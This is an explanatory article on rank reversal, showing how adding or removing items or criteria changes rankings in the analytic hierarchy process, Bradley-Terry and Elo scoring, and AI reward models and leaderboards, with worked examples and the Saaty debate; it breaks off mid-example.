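# Rank reversal: how the set of compared items changes rankings in the analytic hierarchy process, reward models and AI leaderboards

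## Pairwise comparisons, scores and the idea of an irrelevant alternative

Rank reversal is a change in the relative order of two items when other items join or leave the comparison, even though people's judgments about the two stay the same. Decision analysts have argued about it since 1983, mainly over the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a method that the mathematician Thomas Saaty devised for choosing between options on several criteria. The dispute is relevant to AI because developers and users now rank AI models, and individual answers from those models, with related arithmetic. People compare items two at a time, and a formula turns the comparisons into one score per item. How far the older results apply to these rankings depends on which step of the arithmetic produces the reversal.

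In the women's event at the 1995 World Figure Skating Championships, the last skater's result reversed the order of two others, according to a reconstruction in the Flying Colours Maths blog post *Ice, Ice, Maybe*. Skaters received half a point per place in the short programme and a full point per place in the free skate, and the lowest total won. With only Michelle Kwan still to skate, Lu Chen led on 2.5 points. Nicole Bobek had 3.5 (first in the short programme, third in the free skate) and Surya Bonaly had 4 (fourth and second). Kwan then produced the third-best free skate, which moved Bobek down to fourth in that programme and raised her total to 4.5, putting her behind Bonaly, who still had 4. Kwan herself finished fourth overall.

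Bobek led Bonaly by 1.5 points after the short programme. In the free skate, Bonaly gained one point on Bobek while they held neighbouring places, and two once Kwan placed between them. Bruff (2002) attributes the switch to the judges' individual rankings, some of which put Kwan ahead of Bobek. The blog post argues instead that any way of combining the judges' rankings that put Kwan third in the free skate would have had the same effect. The totals support the blog post, because they show that the switch came from the points given for places. The judges' combined ranking of Bonaly and Bobek did not change, since Bonaly was ahead in the free skate both before and after Kwan's performance.

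### From a table of comparisons to one score per item

It is much easier to say which of two answers or two flats is better than to rate each from one to ten, especially when the scale has to stay consistent over a hundred cases. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, similarly say of language models that people recognise acceptable behaviour far better than they can define it. Comparisons can also separate items that receive equal ratings. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, describe a NASA procedure in which astronauts compared 20 features of a space habitat, such as an additional galley or trash storage, partly because several features might have received the same rating. However, comparing every pair takes many more questions than rating each item, since 20 items make 190 pairs.

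In the AHP the answers are ratios. If someone judges A twice as good as B, the table has a 2 in row A, column B, and a ½ in row B, column A. Write $c_{ij}$ for the entry that compares item i with item j. The comparisons are consistent if the ratio of A to C equals the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C, for every three items. So if A is twice as good as B, and B three times as good as C, consistency requires A to be six times as good as C:

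| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |

The scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 reproduce every entry in this table, and any sensible method will find them. People's judgments are rarely this consistent. Suppose the judge rates A only four times as good as C. No three scores now match all the ratios, so a method can only approximate them. The geometric mean method, for example, multiplies the entries in each row and takes the n-th root, where n is the number of items. Here it gives about 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12. This makes A 1.75 times as good as B, although the judge said twice, because the comparisons with C also affect the scores of A and B.

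Saaty's own way is the principal eigenvector. It looks for scores $w_i$ such that

$$\sum_j c_{ij}\,w_j = \lambda_{\max}\,w_i \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest number (eigenvalue) for which such scores exist. Each term $c_{ij}w_j$ is an estimate of item i's score by way of item j (if A is twice B, then A's score should be twice B's), and the eigenvector makes every item's score proportional to the sum of its estimates. With three items the two methods agree. With four or more, and inconsistent judgements, they can differ.

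A full AHP study does this several times over. The decision-maker compares the criteria in pairs to get a weight for each, then compares the options in pairs on each criterion, and finally adds up. Take two flats and two criteria, rent and location. Flat X is three times as good as flat Y on rent, which gives scores of 0.75 and 0.25. Flat Y is four times as good on location, which gives X 0.2 and Y 0.8. If rent matters twice as much as location, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and

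$$X = \tfrac{2}{3}(0.75)+\tfrac{1}{3}(0.2) = 0.57, \qquad Y = \tfrac{2}{3}(0.25)+\tfrac{1}{3}(0.8) = 0.43.$$

The original AHP rule, called the distributive mode, divides each item's score on a criterion by the sum of the scores in the compared set (all the items in the ranking). The scores on each criterion therefore add up to one.

### Scores from votes

A voter who picks one of two answers supplies less than a ratio, only a winner. With many votes, though, the share of wins can do the work of a ratio. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item one score $s$ and makes the chance that i beats j depend only on the difference:

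$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning. The formula assumes the consistency condition, with odds in place of ratios. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. If the true figure differs, no scores can match all three probabilities, and statisticians call the model misspecified.

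To fit the model, a computer looks for the scores that make the sum of

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(s_{\text{winner}}-s_{\text{loser}})}\right)$$

over all votes as small as possible. A win for an item that already leads by two points adds 0.13 to the sum. An upset against the same lead adds 2.13, so upsets pull hard on the scores. The sum takes no notice of which vote came first.

The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess, starts from nearly the same formula but works one game at a time. A player with rating $R_A$ who meets one with rating $R_B$ has the expected result

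$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

and after the game the rating moves to

$$R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A),$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw, and $K$ sets the size of the step. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount the other way. Because each update starts from the current ratings, the order of the games matters. Let A and B both start on 1000, with $K = 32$, and let each win once. If A wins first, A goes to 1016, and then loses slightly more than it gained, because at 1016 it was the favourite. It ends on 998.5 and B on 1001.5. If B wins first, the final ratings are the other way round. The same two results give opposite rankings, and no third player had anything to do with it.

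A Bradley-Terry fit to those two games gives a tie, whatever their order. This is why AI leaderboards that report "Elo" ratings usually don't compute them with the original Elo method. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, fits a Bradley-Terry model to all votes at once, counting a tie as half a win for each side, and calls the resulting scores Elo ratings. Only the scale comes from chess. One unit of Bradley-Terry score is about 174 Elo points, and a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

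In AI, such scores matter most in reward models and leaderboards. A reward model is trained on people's choices between responses, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, to give any single response a score. A language model is then trained to produce high-scoring responses more often.

An arena is a platform where a user asks a question, reads the answers of two anonymous models drawn at random, and votes for the better one. The platform turns the votes into a ranking. SciArena, for example, has ranked 47 models using more than 20,000 votes from researchers.

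### Three conditions with one name

"Independence of irrelevant alternatives" (IIA) means that the order of two items should not depend on a third. At least three different conditions go by that name, and people arguing about rank reversal often conflate them.

The economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that combine voters' rankings into a collective ranking. His condition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), compares two profiles, or lists of everyone's rankings. If every voter orders x and y the same way in both profiles, the rule must also order x and y the same way in both. For example, suppose three voters have the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, best first, and then change their minds only about B, so that the rankings become BAC, CAB and BCA. The first voter still prefers A to C, and the other two still prefer C to A. Majority voting between A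 and C therefore ranks C above A both times, which satisfies Arrow's condition. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last, violates it, because all three items tie on three points in the first profile, while in the second C has three points and A has two.

In this example, the list of alternatives stays fixed while opinion about B varies. Arrow blurred this point by motivating the condition with a candidate who dies after the vote, whose death should not affect the choice among the survivors. In that story the set of available candidates shrinks, but the voters need not have changed their minds about anybody, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused two conditions, and Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman defended a contrary view in 1991.

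Calling a third item "irrelevant" also does not settle whether it carries information about the other two, which is a question of fact. The political theorist Gerry Mackie objected that voters' views of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot in the 2000 American presidential election, were relevant in any ordinary sense to a ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush, unlike their views of Abraham Lincoln. Arrow's condition excludes voters' views of both Nader and Lincoln from the ranking of Gore and Bush.

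The psychologist R. Duncan Luce, writing in 1959, was concerned with choice from a menu. His choice axiom holds that the ratio of two options' choice probabilities does not depend on what else is on the menu. The axiom leads to a simple rule, which Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, write as

$$P(s \text{ from } A) = \frac{v_s}{\sum_{t \in A} v_t},$$

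where $v_s$ is a positive number that measures how desirable option s is. On a menu of two this is the Bradley-Terry model, with $v = e^s$ for an item whose score is $s$. Economists know the general rule as the multinomial logit model and still use it widely, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, note.

Gerard Debreu raised the best-known objection to Luce's rule in 1960. His example used recordings of Debussy and Beethoven, but it became famous as the red bus and the blue bus (Blavatskyy, 2024, *Debreu's choice model*). A traveller who does not care about colour picks each option half the time when offered any two of a red bus, a blue bus and a train. Luce's rule then gives each option a third when all three are on offer. But the second bus should take its share from the first bus, so the train should keep its half and each bus should get a quarter.

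So far only the ratio has changed, but with a slight preference for buses the order can change too. In Gul and colleagues' version, the traveller chooses any one bus over the train 60% of the time. If three buses that differ only in colour are offered, each gets 20% and the train keeps its 40%. Ranked by share of choices, the bus therefore comes first when there is one bus, and the train comes first when there are three. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) distinguish the two failures in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*. They note that "order independence", which requires only that the order of two choice probabilities stay the same, is a much weaker condition than Luce's constant ratio, and that experiments in the 1960s found violations even of that.

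Debreu's example concerns a choice among three items at once. Reward models and arenas use the same formula, but their voters see two items at a time. If the red bus, the blue bus and the train each win half their contests, a Bradley-Terry model with three equal scores fits every pair exactly. A reversal in a ranking built from pairs therefore needs a separate argument.

Rank reversal, which occurred under the skating rules, violates the third condition, stability when the compared set changes. To test for stability, we use a method to rank a set S, add a new item z with whatever judgements it requires, and run the method again with the existing judgements unchanged. The ranking is stable if every pair x and y in S keeps its order.

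A method can satisfy Arrow's condition without being stable. Suppose a committee adopts its chair's ranking when the list has an even number of items and its secretary's when the number is odd. On any fixed list the committee satisfies Arrow's condition, because one person's view of x and y decides their order. But adding an item switches the committee to the other officer's ranking, which reverses every pair on which the two disagree. For methods that work from voters' rankings, full stability does imply Arrow's condition. If removing items never changes the order of those that remain, the order of x and y on a long list must match their order on a list of just those two, which can depend only on how the voters order x and y. Arrow's theorem then applies, so no fully stable method of this kind can also meet a few other modest demands.

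### What does not count as a reversal

Leaderboard rankings change all the time, and most of the changes are harmless. The most common is displacement, where a new model pushes the models below it down one place but leaves the older models in the same order. On October 10, 2026, for example, Arena, a company that ranks AI models by users' votes, added the model claude-opus-5.5-max to a leaderboard for turning images into web pages, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena gives each model its own rank, without ties, so if a new model enters in fifth place, the old fifth moves to sixth and the old sixth to seventh.

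Displacement stops being harmless when ranks are added together. Bobek's move from third to fourth in the free skate was displacement, and it was unfair to no one within the free skate. It led to a reversal only when the rules converted places into points and added them to the points from the short programme.

Adding the same constant to every score is also harmless, because Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Whoever publishes the scores therefore has to fix the zero point by convention. Suppose the convention is an average of 1000, and three models score 1100, 1000 and 900. If a fourth model enters at 800, every score must rise by 50 to restore the average. The original three then score 1150, 1050 and 950, although none of them has improved and the gaps between them are unchanged.

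Rankings can also change for reasons other than a change in the set of compared items. Arena reports that many models shifted after it redefined its score for how reliably a model uses the command line. New votes can swap two models with close scores, whether or not a new model has been added, because the earlier votes were a small sample. Some authors use "rank reversal" more broadly to include changes that occur with a fixed set of items. The reversal that Mazurek and Calvo study in the NASA data appears when the analyst assigns a larger number to "more important", while the features in the table stay the same.

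For scores that express ratios, such as Luce's values or AHP scores, the counterpart of adding a constant is multiplying by a constant. If an exact copy of A is added to the earlier example, where the scores were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the new sum is 1.6. Dividing by it gives 0.375, 0.1875 and 0.0625 for the original three items. All three scores shrink by the same factor, so their order and ratios stay the same. This always holds on a single criterion with consistent comparisons. With several criteria, the factor can differ from one criterion to the next, and Valerie Belton and Tony Gear used this in 1983 to construct a rank reversal.

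## How adding an option reverses a ranking in the AHP

Belton and Gear's example has three items, A, B and C, and three criteria of equal weight. On the first criterion, B is nine times as good as A or C. On the second, A is nine times as good as B or C. The third slightly favours B, with A, B and C in the ratio 8:9:1. The distributive mode divides each score by the sum for its criterion, and an item's total is the average of the three results:

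| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/11 | 9/11 | 8/18 | 0.451 |
| B | 9/11 | 1/11 | 9/18 | 0.470 |
| C | 1/11 | 1/11 | 1/18 | 0.079 |

B wins narrowly. Now add D, an exact copy of B. Nobody revises any judgement about A, B or C, and D simply takes B's score on every criterion:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
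| A | 1/20 | 9/12 | 8/27 | 0.365 |
| B | 9/20 | 1/12 | 9/27 | 0.289 |
| C | 1/20 | 1/12 | 1/27 | 0.057 |
| D | 9/20 | 1/12 | 9/27 | 0.289 |

A is now well ahead. A decision-maker who would have chosen B ends up with A because a second B became available.

Schenkerman tabulates these figures in *Supermatrix in AHP*, and Schoner (1991) confirms in *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP* that the copied item was the preferred one. Later accounts are sometimes less precise. For instance, Mazurek and Calvo write that Belton and Gear introduced a "dominated or nearly identical" item. D is an exact copy of B, and it is not dominated, because no other item is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

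### Where the reversal comes from

Write $x_{ij}$ for item i's score on criterion j before the division, $w_j$ for the weight of the criterion, and $S_j$ for the sum of all the items' scores on it. The total for item i is

$$T_i = \sum_j w_j\,\frac{x_{ij}}{S_j} = \sum_j \left(\frac{w_j}{S_j}\right) x_{ij}.$$

In the second form, the AHP adds up the original scores using the effective weights $w_j/S_j$. The decision-maker chooses $w_j$, but $S_j$ depends on which items are on the list. A new item with score $z_j$ raises the sum to $S_j + z_j$, so it reduces the effective weight by the largest proportion on the criteria where its score is large compared with the existing sum.

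D is strong on criterion 1, where it nearly doubles the sum, and weak on criterion 2, where it hardly changes it:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum without D | 11 | 11 | 18 |
| Sum with D | 20 | 12 | 27 |
| Effective weight without D | 38.3% | 38.3% | 23.4% |
| Effective weight with D | 29.3% | 48.9% | 21.7% |

(The percentages depend on giving C a score of 1 on every criterion. A different unit would change them, but not the factor by which one criterion gains on another.)

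B leads A by eight points on criterion 1, trails by eight on criterion 2 and leads by one on criterion 3. Without D, the first two criteria have the same effective weight, so these differences cancel and the one-point lead on criterion 3 puts B ahead. Adding D makes a point on criterion 2 count for two-thirds more than a point on criterion 1, which puts A ahead. Adding a copy of A instead would raise B's lead from 0.019 to 0.102. Adding a copy of C would add one to every sum and leave B ahead.

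To check this diagnosis, we can undo the change by multiplying each criterion's weight by the factor by which its sum grew (20/11, 12/11 and 27/18). The ratio of A's total to B's then returns to 0.96, its value before we added D. In *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004) make the same correction in another example and also recover the original ratio. Schoner also concludes, using algebra, that the ratio of two totals is guaranteed to stay the same only if all the sums change by the same factor.

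Saaty defended reversals of this kind and did not dispute the arithmetic. Saaty's *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory* explains that nobody revises the criterion weights directly when a new item is added, but they are "rescaled by the alternatives". The disagreement is about whether that rescaling makes sense.

The judgements here are all consistent. On criterion 3, for example, B is 9/8 times as good as A, A is 8 times as good as C, and B is 9 times as good as C, which is the product of the other two. A more careful decision-maker would therefore get the same reversal. *An Analysis of Rank Preservation and Reversal in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Farkas and Rozsa, 1996) treats reversals from inconsistent comparisons, which can occur on a single criterion, as a separate case.

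The formula also limits how large a lead a newcomer can overturn. A newcomer can only raise the sums, so every existing total falls, and the falls add up to the newcomer's own total. For A to overtake B, B has to lose more than its original lead, so the newcomer's total must be larger than that lead. D's total of 0.289 is well above B's lead of 0.019, but a newcomer with a total of 0.05 cannot overturn a lead of 0.10. Mazurek and Calvo illustrate the 1983 result with a newcomer that gets 0.05 while A drops from 0.60 to 0.45 and B rises from 0.40 to 0.50. The distributive mode cannot produce those numbers from unchanged, consistent judgements, because B's total cannot rise.

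### Newcomers that are not copies

Patrick Harker and Luis Vargas defended the AHP in 1987 by arguing that a copy adds nothing to the choice and does not belong on the list. But excluding copies would not prevent reversals. James Dyer answered by making D slightly worse than B, with a score of 8 instead of 9 on criteria 1 and 3. In this version, which Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) discuss, A gets 0.370, B 0.301 and D 0.271, so the reversal is almost unchanged.

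It is also hard to define a copy. Schoner imagines someone choosing a summer activity by enjoyment and cardiovascular benefit, who rates tennis above golf overall and then gives hiking the same scores as tennis. Adding hiking may move golf into first place. Hiking and tennis are copies on these two criteria, even though they are different activities.

Schoner's smallest example has two criteria of equal weight. A and B are in the ratio 1:3 on the first and 3:1 on the second, so they tie at 0.5. Option C is then added, with a 2 on the first criterion and a 1 on the second. B is better than C on the first criterion and equal to it on the second, so there is no reason to choose C. But each score is divided by the sum for its criterion, and adding C raises those sums from 4 and 4 to 6 and 5. The totals become 0.383 for A, 0.350 for B and 0.267 for C, which breaks the tie. With weights of 0.51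 for the first criterion and 0.49 for the second, adding C reverses the ranking. B leads A by 0.505 to 0.495 without C and trails by 0.353 to 0.379 with it.

Dyer and Richard Wendell had already produced a more dramatic case in 1985, with four criteria of equal weight and a newcomer, H, that resembles none of the existing items closely. Schenkerman gives the scores and both sets of totals:

| | Crit. 1 | Crit. 2 | Crit. 3 | Crit. 4 | Total without H | Total with H |
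|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.320 | 0.264 |
| F | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.336 | 0.243 |
| G | 8 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.344 | 0.246 |
| H | 4 | 1 | 8 | 5 | | 0.246 |

Adding H moves E from last to first, while F and G keep their order. Nearly all of E's strength is on criterion 2, where H adds only 1 to a sum of 11. H adds 8 to a sum of 14 on criterion 3 and 5 to a sum of 9 on criterion 4, so the effective weight of criterion 2 rises from 28% to 34%.

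Schenkerman suggests reading the table as four routes between the same two places. Each route has four stretches, and the scores are their lengths. F is the longest route, at 20, followed by G and H at 18 and E at 14. Adding H doesn't change the length of any other route, yet the AHP with equal weights ranks F second without H and last with it. Even without H, it gets the order of total length wrong. A kilometre on the second stretch counts for 1/11 and a kilometre on the first for 1/18, because the routes on the list have longer first stretches. Whether "equal weights" is the right instruction for such a problem is part of the dispute over the method.

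*The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aires and Ferreira, 2018), a review of 130 articles, reports Ahti Salo and Raimo Hämäläinen's finding that adding or deleting other items can bring any item to the top unless some weighted mixture of the other items dominates it. Because of the column sums, each added item lowers the effective weights of the criteria on which it is strong, so a suitable selection of added items can shift the weights a long way towards whichever criterion favours the chosen item. In Belton and Gear's example, this could put A or B first, but never C, because C is no better than B on any criterion.

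Rank reversal also occurs outside constructed examples. In *Market Competitiveness Evaluation of Mechanical Equipment with a Pairwise Comparisons Hierarchical Model*, deleting one option changes the AHP's ranking of the others, even though all the comparisons are consistent.

### Deleting a criterion on which every item ties

Removing a criterion can also change the ranking, even when the items stay the same. Finan and Hurley (2002), in *The analytic hierarchy process*, define a "wash criterion" as one on which the decision-maker is indifferent among all the items. They show that it is safe to drop a wash criterion when all the criteria are on one level. However, AHP users often group criteria under broader headings, weighting each heading and the criteria within it, and dropping a wash criterion can then reverse the ranking.

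Their example, which Wedley and Wijnmalen rework, has two headings with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The first has three criteria, which take 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 of its weight, and the second has two, which take half each. Multiplying gives the overall weight of each criterion. Two items, J and K, have these scores:

| | 1a | 1b | 1c | 2a | 2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall weight | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
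| J | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| K | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

K leads J by 0.523 to 0.477. J and K tie on criterion 1a, so we drop it. The remaining weights under the first heading must again add up to one, so 1b and 1c rise from a fifth each to a half each. J then leads K by 0.51 to 0.49.

Criterion 1a held 60% of the first heading's weight but did not distinguish J from K. Removing it shifts all of its weight to 1b and 1c, raising their combined weight from 0.22 to 0.55, while the combined weight of 2a and 2b stays at 0.45. J does better under the first heading and K under the second, so J overtakes K.

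When all the criteria are on a single level, removing a wash criterion cannot reverse the ranking. If the wash criterion has weight $c_0$, removing it divides every other weight by $1-c_0$, so the gap between J and K grows by the same factor without changing sign. Wedley and Wijnmalen prove that this holds even when the decision-maker's judgements are inconsistent. If the five criteria above are put on one level, dropping 1a leaves K ahead and increases the ratio of its total to J's from 1.096 to 1.147. A criterion on which the items tie can therefore affect how close the result looks even when it cannot affect the order. *Another potential strong shortcoming of AHP* examines the reverse step, adding criteria on which all items perform equally, and reports a significant change in the totals.

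Strictly speaking, this is a relative of rank reversal, since no item enters or leaves. Both involve requiring a group of numbers to add up to one after the group's membership changes. In Belton and Gear's example the group consists of the items' scores on a criterion, and in Finan and Hurley's it consists of the criteria under a heading. Adding an item can also reverse the ranking of J and K. Wedley and Wijnmalen keep all five criteria and add a third item that is much stronger than J or K on 1c and slightly better than K on 2a. The totals become 0.346 for J, 0.333 for the new item and 0.321 for K, so K drops from first to last.

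### How often reversals occur

Constructed examples show that reversals can happen, but not how likely a typical user is to meet one. Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella, in *Rank Reversal in AHP with consistent judgements*, estimated the frequency by simulation. In the case they report in detail, each of four items gets a random whole-number score from 1 to 9 on each of five criteria. The simulation derives every comparison from these scores, so all the judgements are consistent. It draws the criterion weights at random, ranks the four items, removes the last one on the list and ranks the remaining three with the same weights. It repeats this procedure 100,000 times. Removing an item is the reverse of adding one, so it tests for the same reversals.

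When the five criteria had equal weights, the order of the remaining three items changed in about 23% of cases. The frequency fell as the weights became more uneven. Fedrizzi and colleagues measured evenness by the entropy of the weights,

$$H = -\sum_j v_j \ln v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the weight of criterion j. It runs from zero, when one criterion has all the weight, to $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$, when all five have the same. At zero there are no reversals, because only one criterion counts. The trend in between makes sense too: if one criterion already dominates the result, a shift in its effective weight relative to the others changes little.

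The 23% is the chance that at least one of three pairs changes places, so the risk for a particular pair is lower. It also depends on the scores being random and uncorrelated across criteria. Real options may differ more clearly, or be so similar that a committee has trouble separating them. The figure is mainly evidence that reversals do not require carefully chosen numbers.

Fedrizzi and colleagues also simulated group decisions, in which the members' comparisons are averaged (by the geometric mean) before the AHP ranks the items. With five members, reversals were about half as frequent as with one. The researchers take this to suggest that reversals become rarer with consensus. But the simulated members form their judgements independently, so there is no consensus among them, and averaging alone may account for the result. Averaging shrinks the differences between items, and therefore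 the leads. It also makes the removed item's share more similar across the criteria, so that the sums change more evenly. Both effects shrink the change in a lead, but only the first shrinks the lead itself. With five independent members, the spread of the averaged judgements falls by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of five), which fits the halving. Averaging would reduce reversals less in a group whose members already agree.

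A further experiment varied the rule for combining the criteria. Reversals were very rare when the rule was close to multiplying the weighted scores, and became steadily more frequent as it approached the AHP's usual weighted sum.

### Are the scores too imprecise for the example to count?

*The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified* (Kazibudzki, 2022) argues that Belton and Gear's example is ambiguous and that decision analysts should ignore it. On this view, AHP scores only estimate what the decision-maker values, even when the comparisons are perfectly consistent, so a demonstration that treats the scores as exact proves nothing.

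One source of error is Saaty's scale, which allows only the whole numbers from 1 to 9 and their reciprocals. Suppose that four items have true weights of 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15. The first is 1.4 times as good as the second, which a judge using the scale has to round to 1, and the second is 1.67 times as good as the fourth, which rounds to 2. The rounded table is perfectly consistent, but it gives the first three items 0.286 each and the fourth 0.143, so the best item is tied with two others. Kazibudzki (2023), in *The uncertainty related to the inexactitude of prioritization*, discusses this problem at greater length. Kazibudzki also describes a simulation that adds errors to random comparisons, rounds them to the scale, keeps the consistent tables and measures how far the resulting scores are from the true ones.

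The point about precision is correct. B led A by only 0.019 in Belton and Gear's original ranking, so a small error of judgement could have put the wrong item first. But imprecision doesn't explain the reversal, because the same judgements about A and B, with the same errors, go into the calculation before and after D is added. The simulation in the 2022 paper measures only errors in the scores, not changes in their order. Schenkerman's routes are a direct counterexample, since their lengths are known and the reversal still occurs.

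Peng and colleagues raise the narrower objection that the ratio of 9 to 8 on Belton and Gear's third criterion is not on Saaty's scale, and they try several corrections. If A and B both get an 8 on that criterion, they tie at 0.460, and adding the copy of B puts A ahead by 0.37 to 0.28. Peng and colleagues conclude that no reversal has occurred, since neither item was ahead at first. That is true by the definition, but adding the copy still broke the tie against B. In another correction, the judge rounds 9/8 to 1 but leaves the comparisons with C at 9 and 8, which makes the table slightly inconsistent. B then leads by 0.464 to 0.457, and adding Dyer's near-copy puts A ahead by 0.373 to 0.290. In Dyer and Wendell's case, E still goes from last to first after rounding.

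A small change to the example removes the rounding problem. The first two criteria stay as they are, and on the third B is twice as good as A and C, which are equal. Every comparison is then on Saaty's scale, and all of them are consistent. B leads A by 0.470 to 0.386, more than four times its original lead. When a copy of B is added, A leads B by 0.322 to 0.289.

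## Is rank reversal an error? The dispute and the repairs

Saaty and Vargas (1984) replied to Belton and Gear's example within a year, defending the AHP in *The legitimacy of rank reversal*. Harker and Vargas (1990) defended it again in *Reply to "Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process" by J. S. Dyer*, after James Dyer renewed the criticism. The dispute is about whether someone who prefers B to A can have a reason to prefer A once a second B appears, and whether dividing by column sums captures that reason.

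### The argument for allowing reversals

Pairwise comparisons give scores only to the items compared, which Saaty calls relative measurement. Defenders of rank reversal argue that an item's worth can therefore depend on how many other items there are and how good they are, unlike a table's length, which is the same whatever else is in the room. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, conclude that rank "can and should reverse" in some cases, for example when copies or near-copies are added.

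Their main reason is scarcity. They borrow a 1974 example from Corbin and Marley, in which a woman finds two hats in the only shop in a small town and slightly prefers the first. The clerk then brings out another copy of the first hat, and she buys the second hat because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same one. In Ernest Forman's example, Susan is better than Jack at everything except computer work, which the company badly needs, so Jack ranks higher. The company then hires John, who also has computer skills, though fewer than Jack, and Susan becomes more valuable than Jack.

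The defenders also appeal to how people choose. A shop sells one product for $150 and another for $300, which customers think is too expensive. When the seller adds a similar product at $1,000, customers prefer the $300 one. The $1,000 product is a decoy, which changes how buyers see another item. Saaty argues that utility theory, which gives each item a value of its own, fails to account for such behaviour. A method that can never reverse a ranking would therefore be wrong about real decisions.

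Saaty adds that other methods reverse rankings too. One example, from Zeleny, concerns lotteries with two possible outcomes of unknown probability. The first lottery pays 4 or 3, and the second pays 6 or 0. If the rule is to pick the lottery with the highest expected payoff over the widest range of probabilities, the first wins by 60% to 40%. Adding a third lottery that always pays 3.3 takes away half of the first one's range, so the second now wins with 40% against 30% for each of the others. However, this reversal comes from the rule, and ranking by average payoff avoids it. If all probabilities are equally likely, the averages are 3.5, 3.0 and 3.3, so the first lottery beats the second with or without the third.

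### Did anyone's judgement change?

Critics of the AHP agree that some reversals are reasonable. Luce and Howard Raiffa described one in 1957. A man in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon, though he would order steak in a first-rate one. The waiter then mentions that snails and frog's legs are available. The man detests both, but he believes only good restaurants serve them, so he concludes that the cook is good and changes his order to steak.

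Zalkind (2008), in *Justified and Unjustified Rank Reversal in Decision Aid Methodologies*, turns this into a test. Once the new item is known, the decision-maker can revise every earlier assessment. A reversal is justified if it results from these revisions. If the calculation reverses the order even though no assessment has changed, the method is at fault. By this test Belton and Gear's reversal is unjustified, because all the judgements stay the same.

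Schoner suggests that another sign of a justified reversal is that it remains after the item that prompted it is gone. If the kitchen runs out of frog's legs, the man still wants steak, but removing D from Belton and Gear's list puts B back in first place. This test works less well when scarcity causes the reversal. The woman might well return to the first hat if its twin went to a customer on another continent, and her earlier change of mind would still have been sensible. Zalkind's test gives the better answer because the woman's view of how rare the hat was did change.

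Saaty's own calculation for the hats includes that change. It uses two criteria, style with a weight of 0.4 and rareness with 0.6. The first hat is three times as good on style and the two are equally rare, so the first leads by 0.6 to 0.4. When a copy of the first hat is added, Saaty enters a new judgement that makes the other hat six times as good on rareness, and that hat wins by about 0.51 to 0.25. Without the new judgement, the distributive mode keeps the first hat ahead by 0.37 to 0.26, and it would stay ahead with any number of copies.

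Saaty and colleagues later reject a criterion for the number of copies, because it would make each item's score depend on the others. But the hat calculation needs such a criterion. In *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings in the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes*, Saaty contrasts the hats with computers, where a buyer doesn't care how many identical machines are in the shop, and lets the decision-maker decide whether number should count. The column sums are the same for hats and computers, so someone has to specify separately whether the number of copies matters. Schoner likewise says that scarcity, if it matters, belongs on the list of criteria.

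The staff example has a similar gap. Hiring John meets part of the company's need for computer skills, which is a good reason to value Jack's skills less. If John has only applied, and the company will hire one person, that need hasn't changed. The distributive mode lowers the effective weight of computer skills by the same amount in both cases.

Decoys are an even weaker argument for the distributive mode, because the mode can move the ranking in the wrong direction. In Saaty's numerical example, A is five times as good as B on quality and B is three times as good as A on price, with equal weights, so A leads by 0.542 to 0.458. When C is added, with the same quality as A and a price half as attractive, B overtakes A by 0.379 to 0.338. But C resembles the $1,000 product in the shop, where customers moved towards the $300 product, which corresponds to A. Any decoy that equals A on quality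 and is worse on price will lower A's score relative to B's, because it reduces the effective weight of quality, A's better criterion.

Another of Saaty's examples has a phantom car, which a company advertises but never builds. It is more expensive and slightly more efficient than the existing cars, and Saaty presents it as lifting an efficient car above a cheap one. But in the totals, which come from the ideal mode described below, the efficient car already leads by 0.67 to 0.60 without the phantom, and adding the phantom cuts that lead from 0.07 to 0.05.

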